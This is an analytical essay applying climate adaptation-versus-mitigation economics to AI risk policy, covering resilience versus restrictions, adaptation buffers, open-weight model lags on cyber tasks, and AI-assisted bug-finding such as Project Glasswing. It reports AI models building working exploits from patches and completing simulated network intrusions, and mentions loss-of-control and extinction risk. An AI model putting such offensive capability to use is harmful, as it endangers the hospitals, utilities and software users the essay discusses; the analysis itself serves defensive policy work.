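Planners will often not know the floor, F. If the planner in this example must choose before learning it, only its average value matters, because the expected loss rises linearly with F. A planner who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the floor is 1,000 and an 80 per cent chance that it is zero should follow the plan for a floor of 200, which splits spending equally between mitigation and adaptation.

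A planner who assumes there is no floor, when it is really 1,000, spends $23 million on damage control that does nothing and ends up $70.8 million worse off than with the best plan. Assuming a floor of 1,000 when there is none costs $19.2 million. This difference assumes that prevention works equally well whatever the floor, which is disputed for AI.

### What climate models find

Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, applied this kind of reasoning to climate policy using the theory of endogenous risk, in which people's own choices help determine the risks they face. Farmers and homeowners adapt regardless of what their governments decide, and this changes both the costs and the benefits of cutting emissions. In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC warned that governments that ignore private adaptation are likely to spend more than necessary without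 reducing risk any further.

*AD-DICE* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) estimates the best mix of mitigation and adaptation by modifying DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. Nordhaus assumed that people adapt as well as they can, but he included the effect of adaptation in a single figure for damage. *AD-DICE* splits that figure into the gross damage, the share of it that adaptation removes, and the cost of removing that share.

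In their fitted model, adaptation is very cheap at first but quickly becomes expensive. If P is the share of gross damage that adaptation removes, the cost as a fraction of world output is 0.115 × P^3.6. Removing 15 per cent of the damage costs about 0.01 per cent of output, and removing a third costs about 0.2 per cent. Removing all of it would cost 11.5 per cent, roughly six times the gross damage the model gives for 2.3°C of warming. Under the best policy, adaptation removes between 9 and 45 per cent of the damage over the modelled period, and 33 per cent on average.

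They then compared four policies and found that using both responses was best, followed by adaptation alone, mitigation alone and neither. The two were substitutes in the economist's sense, since each was worth less when the other was available. The best policy still used moderate amounts of both, because the cost of each rises steeply with use.

Adaptation did better than mitigation mainly because its benefits came sooner. Emission cuts brought few benefits for about 60 years, and adaptation remained more beneficial until 2140, or until 2100 according to the paper's conclusion. A higher discount rate, which makes future benefits count for less than present ones, therefore moves spending from mitigation to adaptation. De Bruin and colleagues warn that policymakers who look only at the near future may overinvest in adaptation and leave later generations with the damage.

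AD-DICE's ranking of adaptation above mitigation is weak evidence about other hazards. The model sets no hard limits on adaptation, so enough money removes any damage. It also leaves out uncertainty and irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. It assumes that adaptation pays off in the same decade that people pay for it, which fits air conditioning better than sea walls. The AD-DICE paper acknowledges that a model built on different assumptions might rank the policies differently.

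Governments may also adapt badly. In a follow-up, *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions*, de Bruin and Dellink (2009) found that investing far too much in adaptation can be very harmful, because each further reduction in damage costs much more than the last.

### When mitigation makes adaptation work better

Ingham and colleagues found one special case in which the two responses are complements even in the narrow sense. It can arise when the cost of adapting depends on how much mitigation there is. In the model above, this means letting the loss depend on both kinds of spending, L(a, m). The cross-derivative of the expected loss then has two parts:

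p′(m)·L_a + p(m)·L_am

Here L_a is the rate at which damage control lowers the loss, and L_am is how that rate changes as m rises. The first part is positive, as before, because a less likely disaster makes damage control less valuable. The second is negative if spending on m makes each dollar of damage control more effective. The two responses are complements when the second part outweighs the first.

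Slower warming could make adaptation more effective. London waited 29 years after the 1953 flood for a working Thames Barrier, and a barrier that comes so late protects better if the sea has risen slowly in the meantime. In *Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools for reducing the risk of climate impacts*, Yohe and Strzepek (2007) studied flooding on the Brahmaputra and the Ganges. They found that mitigation made adaptation better at keeping floods below a critical threshold where climate change was smooth and manageable, but could make adaptation less productive for a time where the climate varied more from period to period.

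Mitigation can also weaken a society's ability to adapt. De Bruin and colleagues cite work on malaria by Tol and Dowlatabadi, which found that overly ambitious emission cuts could worsen the effects of climate change by reducing that ability. An AI restriction would create a similar problem if it kept a capable model from a hospital's security team as well as from people attacking the hospital.

### Disasters too large for an average

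All of these calculations use an average loss, and in 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for climate change the average might be infinite. Scientists cannot rule out extreme warming, and in Weitzman's model, as outcomes get worse, their probability falls too slowly to offset the greater losses. Statisticians call such a probability distribution fat-tailed.

The Pareto distribution gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose no loss is smaller than k, and the probability that a loss exceeds a larger amount x is (k/x)^α. The exponent α measures how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite.

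Suppose adaptation removes a fixed share s of every loss, as it does in any one decade of AD-DICE. The probability that the remaining loss exceeds x is then ((1 − s)k/x)^α. The exponent is unchanged, so an infinite average stays infinite even if adaptation removes 99 per cent of every loss. A cap on the loss makes the average finite. With α equal to 1, the average loss before adaptation is about 7.9k if the cap is 1,000 times k, and about 14.8k if it is a million times k.

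Few real adaptations reduce every loss by the same proportion. A sea wall prevents nearly all the damage from a small flood but very little from a flood that pours over it. It is therefore least effective against extreme floods, the cases that matter most to this argument.

Mitigation has no automatic advantage here, because half of an infinite expected loss is still infinite. It helps only if it rules out the extreme outcomes, for instance by keeping greenhouse gas concentrations below the range where extreme warming is possible. Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman's result needs strong assumptions about how fat the tail is and how badly people fare as consumption falls towards zero. Real losses do have an upper bound, extinction, but that bound is so high that the expected loss still depends heavily on how likely losses are to come near it.

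### The taboo on adaptation

In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything a "kind of laziness". Ian Burton, a geographer who began working on climate adaptation in the 1990s, encountered this attitude among mitigation researchers. In Ostrander's *The Fervent Debate Over the Best Way to Confront Global Warming*, he recalls that they told him he was undermining their case and treated him as an enemy.

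Environmentalists' fears explain only part of the neglect of adaptation. Negotiators from rich countries avoided the subject because they feared that discussing it would make their countries liable for its cost. Many fossil fuel lobbyists and their allies avoided it because they denied that the planet was warming, and discussing how to adapt would have contradicted that claim.

In the Nature commentary *Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) argued that the taboo on adaptation could no longer hold. One of their reasons was that emission cuts take decades to affect the climate, and people need protection sooner (passage reproduced in Forest Policy Pub, 2019). They also thought that building resilient societies would do more to secure the future than cutting emissions alone, according to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global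 warming*.

They also pointed out that much of the danger has little to do with emissions. Their example was malaria (Washington Times, 2007). One study they cited projected that the population at risk would double by 2080 without any climate change, and that climate change would raise the risk by at most 7 per cent. This supports malaria programmes whatever happens to the climate, but it is a poor argument against emission cuts, because they also reduce many other harms, including some after 2080.

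Gore had changed his mind about adaptation by 2008. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) quotes him telling The Economist, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention". Pielke welcomed this but objected to treating adaptation as a cost of failing to cut emissions. He argued that better flood defences in New Orleans or New Delhi would make sense even if the climate were not changing, and he expected adaptation to stay poorly funded as long as governments tied its budget to carbon.

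### Does learning about adaptation weaken support for emission cuts?

Many campaigners feared that people would push less for emission cuts if they thought more about adaptation, according to an Economist article quoted in Discover. Pielke disputed this assumption in *LA Times on Adaptation* (2008), calling it one of the most insidious in the climate debate.

Lara Hansen, an ecotoxicologist who worked on adaptation for the World Wildlife Fund, believed the opposite. She told Ostrander that adaptation is "the gateway drug to mitigation", because people who see how much they would have to change start to prefer cutting emissions. At a workshop in Florida in 2006, she showed fishing and tourism businesses a simulation of a hurricane surge on top of two metres of sea-level rise. In the simulation, little of the Florida Keys remained above water except some highway bridges and a cemetery. The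 audience asked to see it three more times, and Hansen later heard that interest in mitigation in the region had grown, though this is one anecdote from someone with a stake in the answer.

Psychologists' experiments mostly go against the campaigners' fear. *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate* (Evans, Milfont and Lawrence, 2014) found that effect among people in New Zealand. *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico and colleagues, 2015) found no sign that it reduced support among Americans. In Britain, Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh (2016) gave people one of four texts, each about either personal or government action on either adaptation or mitigation. Overall, people who read about adaptation were no less favourable to mitigation than people who read about mitigation.

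These results can be consistent with the economic model, in which cheaper adaptation should reduce the demand for mitigation. Readers of a text about sea walls may learn that adaptation is cheap, but they may also learn that the danger is serious enough to need sea walls, which should make them want more of both responses. Under the model, some loss of support would also be reasonable, because someone who discovers that a cheap measure prevents most of the harm has good grounds for wanting less of an expensive one.

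The experiments measured what people said after reading a short text. The older fear was that adaptation would crowd out mitigation among negotiators and ministries too, since they divide limited money and attention between the two. A survey cannot settle whether this happens.

### Resilience or regulation for AI

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 post by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, raises the suspicion that people in AI safety are repeating the mistake of treating adaptation as surrender. It also notes that mitigation through control at the source might be easier for AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while climate change has billions of emitters.

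The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the best-known case for resilience over restrictions. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers could justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal democratic procedure.

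Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection is practical. Nuclear weapons controls are enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that the public can get capabilities close to the frontier within a few months. To delay access for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, perhaps license every release, and keep tightening the rules as the technology improved. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, leaving a society that had relied on them unprepared.

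They prefer to spend on measures that work wherever an attack comes from, such as security testing for schools and hospitals and better screening of DNA orders. They cite the 1990s, when the US government tried to keep encryption software from spreading for fear that criminals would use it. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

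In the model's terms, Kapoor and Narayanan are arguing that prevention at the source also has a floor, a probability of disaster that it cannot reduce further. Suppose, in the example with a loss floor of 200, that restrictions on AI are the only form of prevention and can remove at most half the probability of disaster. The best plan is then to spend nothing on restrictions and $20.8 million on damage control, instead of $13.9 million on each. If they are right about how quickly capabilities spread, a preference for resilience follows even from a model that isn't biased against prevention.

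Their argument is about misuse by people, though, and the precedents they cite are harms that society was still able to respond to. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, but the companies that had to fix the software survived.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the nonprofit Evitable, expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years if nothing changes (Krueger, 2026). He thinks human extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not. "All other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", he writes, and he calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

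For extinction itself, the model supports Krueger. Nobody would remain to recover, so damage control could not reduce the loss. This holds even if prevention cannot eliminate the risk. If prevention could remove only half the probability of extinction, the best plan would still spend $18.3 million on it and nothing on damage control.

Calling resilience in general "meaningless" goes too far. A hospital's backup systems save patients this year whatever happens later, and they remain useful unless humanity goes extinct. A society can also plan to limit the damage from ordinary cyberattacks while working to prevent anything that could end in extinction. But a ban could not apply to one danger alone. It would also hold back tools for defenders and scientists, and it would face the enforcement problems that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. The case for a ban therefore depends on how likely extinction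 is and whether governments could enforce it, and Krueger's short essay gives little evidence on either.

Others want to slow AI to give society time to adapt. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it listed time to adapt among its hopes for the pause. On this view mitigation and adaptation are complements in the narrow sense, because a delay lets each dollar spent on preparation achieve more before the danger arrives.

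Kapoor and Narayanan accept a modest version of this. They write that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, and they regard export controls on AI chips as a moderate measure on which reasonable people can disagree. They disagree with supporters of a slowdown about how much time can be gained through restrictions and what the downsides of gaining more would be.

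They also argue that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of these. Restricting a few companies takes only a decision by the executive and puts the burden on the firms that create the risk. Restrictions could therefore crowd out adaptation, the reverse of what climate campaigners feared. Simons and colleagues describe pressure in the other direction, from technology companies that invoke resilience to argue against regulation. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

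## How long does society have to adapt to a new AI capability?

Supporters and critics of restrictions on AI both accept that a delay can help defenders. How much it helps depends on how long it lasts and how long the defences take to build. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time available an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when models with those capabilities are widely available.

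### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The buffer ends because matching an existing model keeps getting cheaper, a trend Bernardi and colleagues also stress. Training the best model costs more each year, however, because developers keep using more computing power. Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets, which concern the most advanced systems of the moment, from fixed-capability targets, which concern one particular ability, such as guiding a novice through an attack on the US power grid. Fixed-capability targets get harder to meet each year.

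To show where this leads, Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, reports a shorter wait, with models small enough for a consumer graphics card matching frontier performance within a year or less.

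Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability for a limited time, as already happens when companies keep their newest models private and open-weight equivalents follow months later. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, and she approves of uplift trials, in which a company measures how much its model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. After OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

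### How far open-weight models trail

Most measurements cover only the later part of the buffer, from when a capability first appears in a closed model to when it appears in an open-weight one. Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. In their earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

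The four-month figure comes from a generous rule, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the test data. When the researchers instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. They suspect the true gap is larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and because companies hold back some of their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because some outside firms that host open-weight models run them badly.

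A general index is a poor guide to any one danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked specifically at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that usually take ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

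AISI also tested how far models could get in attacking simulated company networks. One attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put open-weight models' overall lag behind closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

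The networks had no active defenders, and AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI also warns that its result does not show how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

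Later measurements differ. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 had matched the level that frontier closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of cyber ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

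In November the testing company Vals compared models' scores in simulated break-ins. An OpenAI model available only to approved customers met about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The difference was larger in the harder of two scenarios, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. Every group used different models and tests, so the figures do not form a trend, but a planner who assumed a lag of three to seven months would be close to most of them.

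Cost adds little to the time society has to adapt. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for closed models that performed equally well or better.

The earlier part of the buffer, between a forecast and the capability's first appearance, is harder to measure and may sometimes be close to zero. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, note that new capabilities often emerge unexpectedly. Mythos became good at hacking through training for software engineering. They expect training for biological research, a leading goal of the laboratories, to similarly make the models more useful for designing weapons.

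### How long defences take

Software fixes are among the quickest defences. Companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own products. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start may have been enough.

A fix protects only the people who install it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after patches were released to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8 per cent were still unfixed after a year. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect users who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

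This kind of secrecy now gives defenders less time, because attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was. When Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working exploits from eight of them on its own. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users to produce working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore gives no protection here.

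People's capacity to respond can also limit how fast society adapts. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that observers called "Black October", and cites reports that emergency responders were strained. He reads this as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing software. He also expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

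Replacing old equipment takes much longer than patching software. Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP in April 2014, and the British government told hospital trusts to have plans to stop using it by April 2015. Some trusts still used it in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world. The National Audit Office found that the attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 trusts. Most of the infected machines ran a newer version of Windows, for which Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack.

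*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes worse delays at utilities, where software can go unpatched for years or even decades. Some plants cannot stop running for an update. Others depend on a supplier that has gone out of business, or on equipment that works only with the old version. Recovery can also be slow, because a large power transformer burned out by an attack can take years to replace.

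Vaccine development times vary widely. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine less than 11 months later. The previous record was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Covid-19 was a favourable case because researchers had already spent years working on related coronaviruses. Even then, most of the world had to wait for doses after the first approval.

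Legislation can take as long as replacing equipment. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The law entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties were due to apply later. In the United States, Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought in July 2026 that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI bill that year.

### A ten-month buffer

Suppose analysts foresee a new hacking capability six months before the first closed model has it, and an open-weight model matches that model four months later. Defenders have a buffer of ten months. A software company that needs three months to write and distribute its patches finishes with seven months to spare. A hospital group that needs 24 months to replace its old systems is exposed for 14 months. The numbers are invented, but the four-month lag is close to measured lags between closed and open-weight models.

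| Case | Months available for work | Spare time after a 3-month patch cycle | Exposure during a 24-month replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Nobody foresees the capability | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Defenders take 5 months to act on the forecast | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| A restriction delays open-weight release by 6 months | 16 | 13 | 8 |

Six months of hesitation would cancel out the time the hospitals gain from a six-month restriction. To protect them fully through delay alone, a government would have to extend the lag from four months to 18, more than twice the longest 2026 measurement above.

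Exposure can also be partial. If the hospital group replaces its systems at a steady rate, it will have replaced about 40 per cent of them by the time the open-weight model appears, and it can start with intensive care. It could also disconnect some old machines from the network until they are replaced.

The calculation covers one capability at a time. If a new one arrived every eight months and each required a 24-month programme, the hospitals would be running three programmes at once. Toner warns about such overlaps, and would not expect adaptation buffers to be enough if several new forms of misuse, economic disruption, a geopolitical crisis and a risk of losing control of AI systems all came within a few years. A single threat could also be too much for the buffers. For example, someone might discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking,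 when it would be too late to delay their release.

Some defences take longer to build than a buffer of this size allows, so work on them has to begin before anyone can forecast the capability in detail. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to prepare for biological threats in advance by setting up DNA synthesis screening and pathogen surveillance and stockpiling protective equipment, because a country cannot put these defences in place in the weeks after a dangerous model appears.

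### The dispute over restricting access

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather keep a dangerous capability away from terrorists altogether than rely on defences that a utility might need years to put in place. They argue that attackers have the advantage in biology, where a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen, and in critical infrastructure, where patches come late or never. They call for nonproliferation, the policy governments have used to try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

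Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, by licensing sales and recording every resale. The chips could also check which country they were in and shut down if they had been smuggled. Developers would guard model weights against thieves and disloyal employees, and build safeguards into their public models. The plan does not try to keep AI from rival superpowers, because Hendrycks and colleagues consider that level of security implausible. They worry more about public release of the weights, which would give terrorists access to them.

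In support of chip controls, they report a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance. This is good evidence that more computing power produces better models, but not that a given level of performance stays expensive, which a lasting nonproliferation policy requires.

Toner accepts most of their premises, including that a single attack could be catastrophic, but thinks an indefinite ban on access would be ineffective and would damage freedom. Export controls cannot stop someone from running eight graphics chips in a basement. She would accept a modest delay and use it to prepare on a large scale, such as by helping utilities rework their security and getting the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents.

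She adds that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want a delay of a year or two. That would help the hospitals in the example significantly, but it would be hard for one government to impose, since both open-weight models in AISI's July comparison came from Chinese companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews did not appear to cover open-weight models.

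Kapoor and Narayanan put resilience first in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but their position is closer to Toner's than the labels make it seem. They concede that restricting access might help for a few months at most. They disagree more directly with Hendrycks and colleagues about biology, arguing that someone with instructions for a pathogen still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill, and that governments can tighten control over some of these now.

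The measured lags support Kapoor and Narayanan on cyberattacks, where restrictions have so far gained little more than months. They are much weaker evidence about biology, because AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. Biological defences also take the longest to put in place, so each extra month of delay could be worth having if governments used it.

Restrictions can also shorten the buffer. In June 2026 the Trump administration abruptly banned worldwide access to Mythos and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both measures at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that such improvised bans will discourage companies from disclosing dangerous capabilities. An executive who found dangerous biological abilities in an unreleased model might hesitate to tell officials, who would then lose time to prepare. A law requiring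 companies to report such findings would reduce this problem, but Congress would have to pass it.

### Slowing development to gain time

Developers could also give society more time to adapt by slowing their own progress, much as slower warming gives a city longer to raise its sea wall. By July 2026, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, frontier laboratories had raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown but acknowledged that none of them could bring one about alone.

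The ten-month example shows why they would need to coordinate. Suppose the closed laboratories slow down and the hacking capability appears in month 12 instead of month 6. If open-weight developers trail by four months because they learn from the leaders, the capability spreads in month 16, and the hospitals' exposure falls from 14 months to eight. If the open-weight developers can build the capability on their own in month 10, the slowdown doesn't shorten the exposure. It also does some harm, because defenders lose the four months in which they would have had the better model to themselves.

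The benefit therefore depends on why open-weight models lag, which can't be determined from measurements of the lag. A slowdown that included the leading Chinese developers would avoid the problem, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary one would last. They argue that armed forces want many of the capabilities such an agreement would hold back, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

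Toner's distinction gives some reason to think that pacing is more practical than permanent nonproliferation. Pacing concerns only the frontier, so inspectors would have to watch the largest computing clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but could ignore gaming computers. Toner considers export controls much more realistic for pacing. She also thinks that features built into chips might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance, though these features would first need much more engineering work.

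## Can defensive technology keep up with AI-enabled attacks?

Extra months help only if defenders can use them. That depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, given what each must spend. Scholars of war developed the idea for weapons and fortifications. The balance also depends on who has the technology and what they can do with it, so it can shift even when the technology stays the same.

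### What moves the balance

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that an intruder could use. Attackers find a share a of them, defenders independently find a share d, and defenders fix a share r of what they find. On average, the number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

100 · a · (1 − r·d)

If defenders get a good bug-finding tool first, they might find 90 of 100 flaws while attackers find 10. Attackers would then have one usable flaw on average, provided defenders fix everything they find. If attackers get the tool first and the shares are reversed, they would have 81. But a head start does little for defenders who can't make repairs. If they fix only one in eight of the flaws they find, attackers can still use about nine of their ten.

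The next table shows what happens once both sides have the same tool.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 87 |

Suppose attackers and defenders use the same tool to find flaws. If defenders fix every flaw they find, improving the tool helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). If defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, every improvement helps attackers. This model overstates the attackers' advantage in one respect, because two sides with the same tool will tend to find the same flaws, but that overlap helps defenders only if they make the repairs.

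Attackers' chances also depend on whether one flaw is enough. Even in the best case in the bottom row, they have about a 63 per cent chance of holding at least one usable flaw. If they must get through three separate layers, each with those odds, the chance falls to 25 per cent. Firefox works roughly this way. Mozilla explains that one serious bug usually isn't enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs each website's code in a sealed-off process that an intruder must also break out of.

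### Defensive acceleration

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme to favour defence over attack, which he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Society would put extra effort into technologies that protect people, such as secure software and clean indoor air, rather than speed up or slow down technology in general. It would try to have these protections in place before the threats arrive.

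In a later essay, *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin compares this to armouring the sheep instead of hunting down all the wolves. He prefers defences that many people can own and run, because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. He also thinks slowing the development of superintelligent AI would be good, because it would give civilisation more time to prepare.

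Buterin expects cybersecurity to eventually favour defence strongly. If everyone has excellent bug-finding tools, developers can run them on each program before release and leave attackers little to find. He makes exceptions for flaws that come from misunderstanding what people want the software to do, and for components where security matters less. He concedes that his forecast is more optimistic than mainstream expert opinion. Part of his evidence is a trend of falling bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, which is weak evidence for such a strong claim.

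His argument is most convincing for future software. It applies less to hospitals and power companies, which run old systems and update them slowly.

### Earlier bug-finding tools

Defenders have been through a similar change before. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe two kinds of automated tool for finding software flaws. Fuzzers feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, while other tools work out mathematically which inputs could cause a failure. Both have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Yet they became mainly defensive tools. Organisations interested in defence paid for much of their development, and defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

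Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the wider history of internet security had painful moments. For a brief period, they write, the balance between attackers and defenders was completely upset, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government help could have reduced the damage.

Fuzzing is an encouraging but incomplete precedent. A fuzzer typically finds crashes, and a skilled person then has to work out whether an intruder could exploit them. Recent models can do some of that work too, as Mythos Preview did when it built working exploits from Firefox patches. Attackers therefore need less skill to exploit a flaw once it has been found.

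### Project Glasswing: finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a direct test of whether it works to give defenders a tool first. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more would join.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after the first month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high or critical. The report also cites AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish.

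Mozilla's experience shows how well AI-assisted defense can go. It released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, and rated 180 of them high severity. One bug it fixed was 15 years old and another was 20. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. The engineers also saw the models repeatedly try and fail to escape the browser's sealed-off process by one route, because Mozilla had already redesigned the browser to close that route.

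The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that defects are finite and defenders can "finally find them all", though Mozilla had not yet found all of Firefox's. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. If that holds for other software, Mythos's advantage is speed and cost, and a defender with enough staff can match it.

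Few open-source projects have Mozilla's resources. (Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse, often maintained by volunteers.) Anthropic used its models to scan such projects itself and publishes a running count. The figures from Anthropic (2026) for 2 November were:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
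| Reviewed candidates that the firms judged valid | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than one in fifty of all the candidates. The first ratio should rise as they work through recent reports. It may also understate their effort, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review and some of those are probably mistaken. Even so, one in eight is well below the half needed in the model above when tools are shared.

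The shortage is mostly of people to fix the flaws. In May Anthropic reported that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By contrast, companies using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually go through volunteers.

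Critics dispute how useful the findings are. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks readers to trust figures they cannot check. Claude's severity ratings are one weak point. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings high or critical, while maintainers rating the same findings put only 51.3 per cent in those categories.

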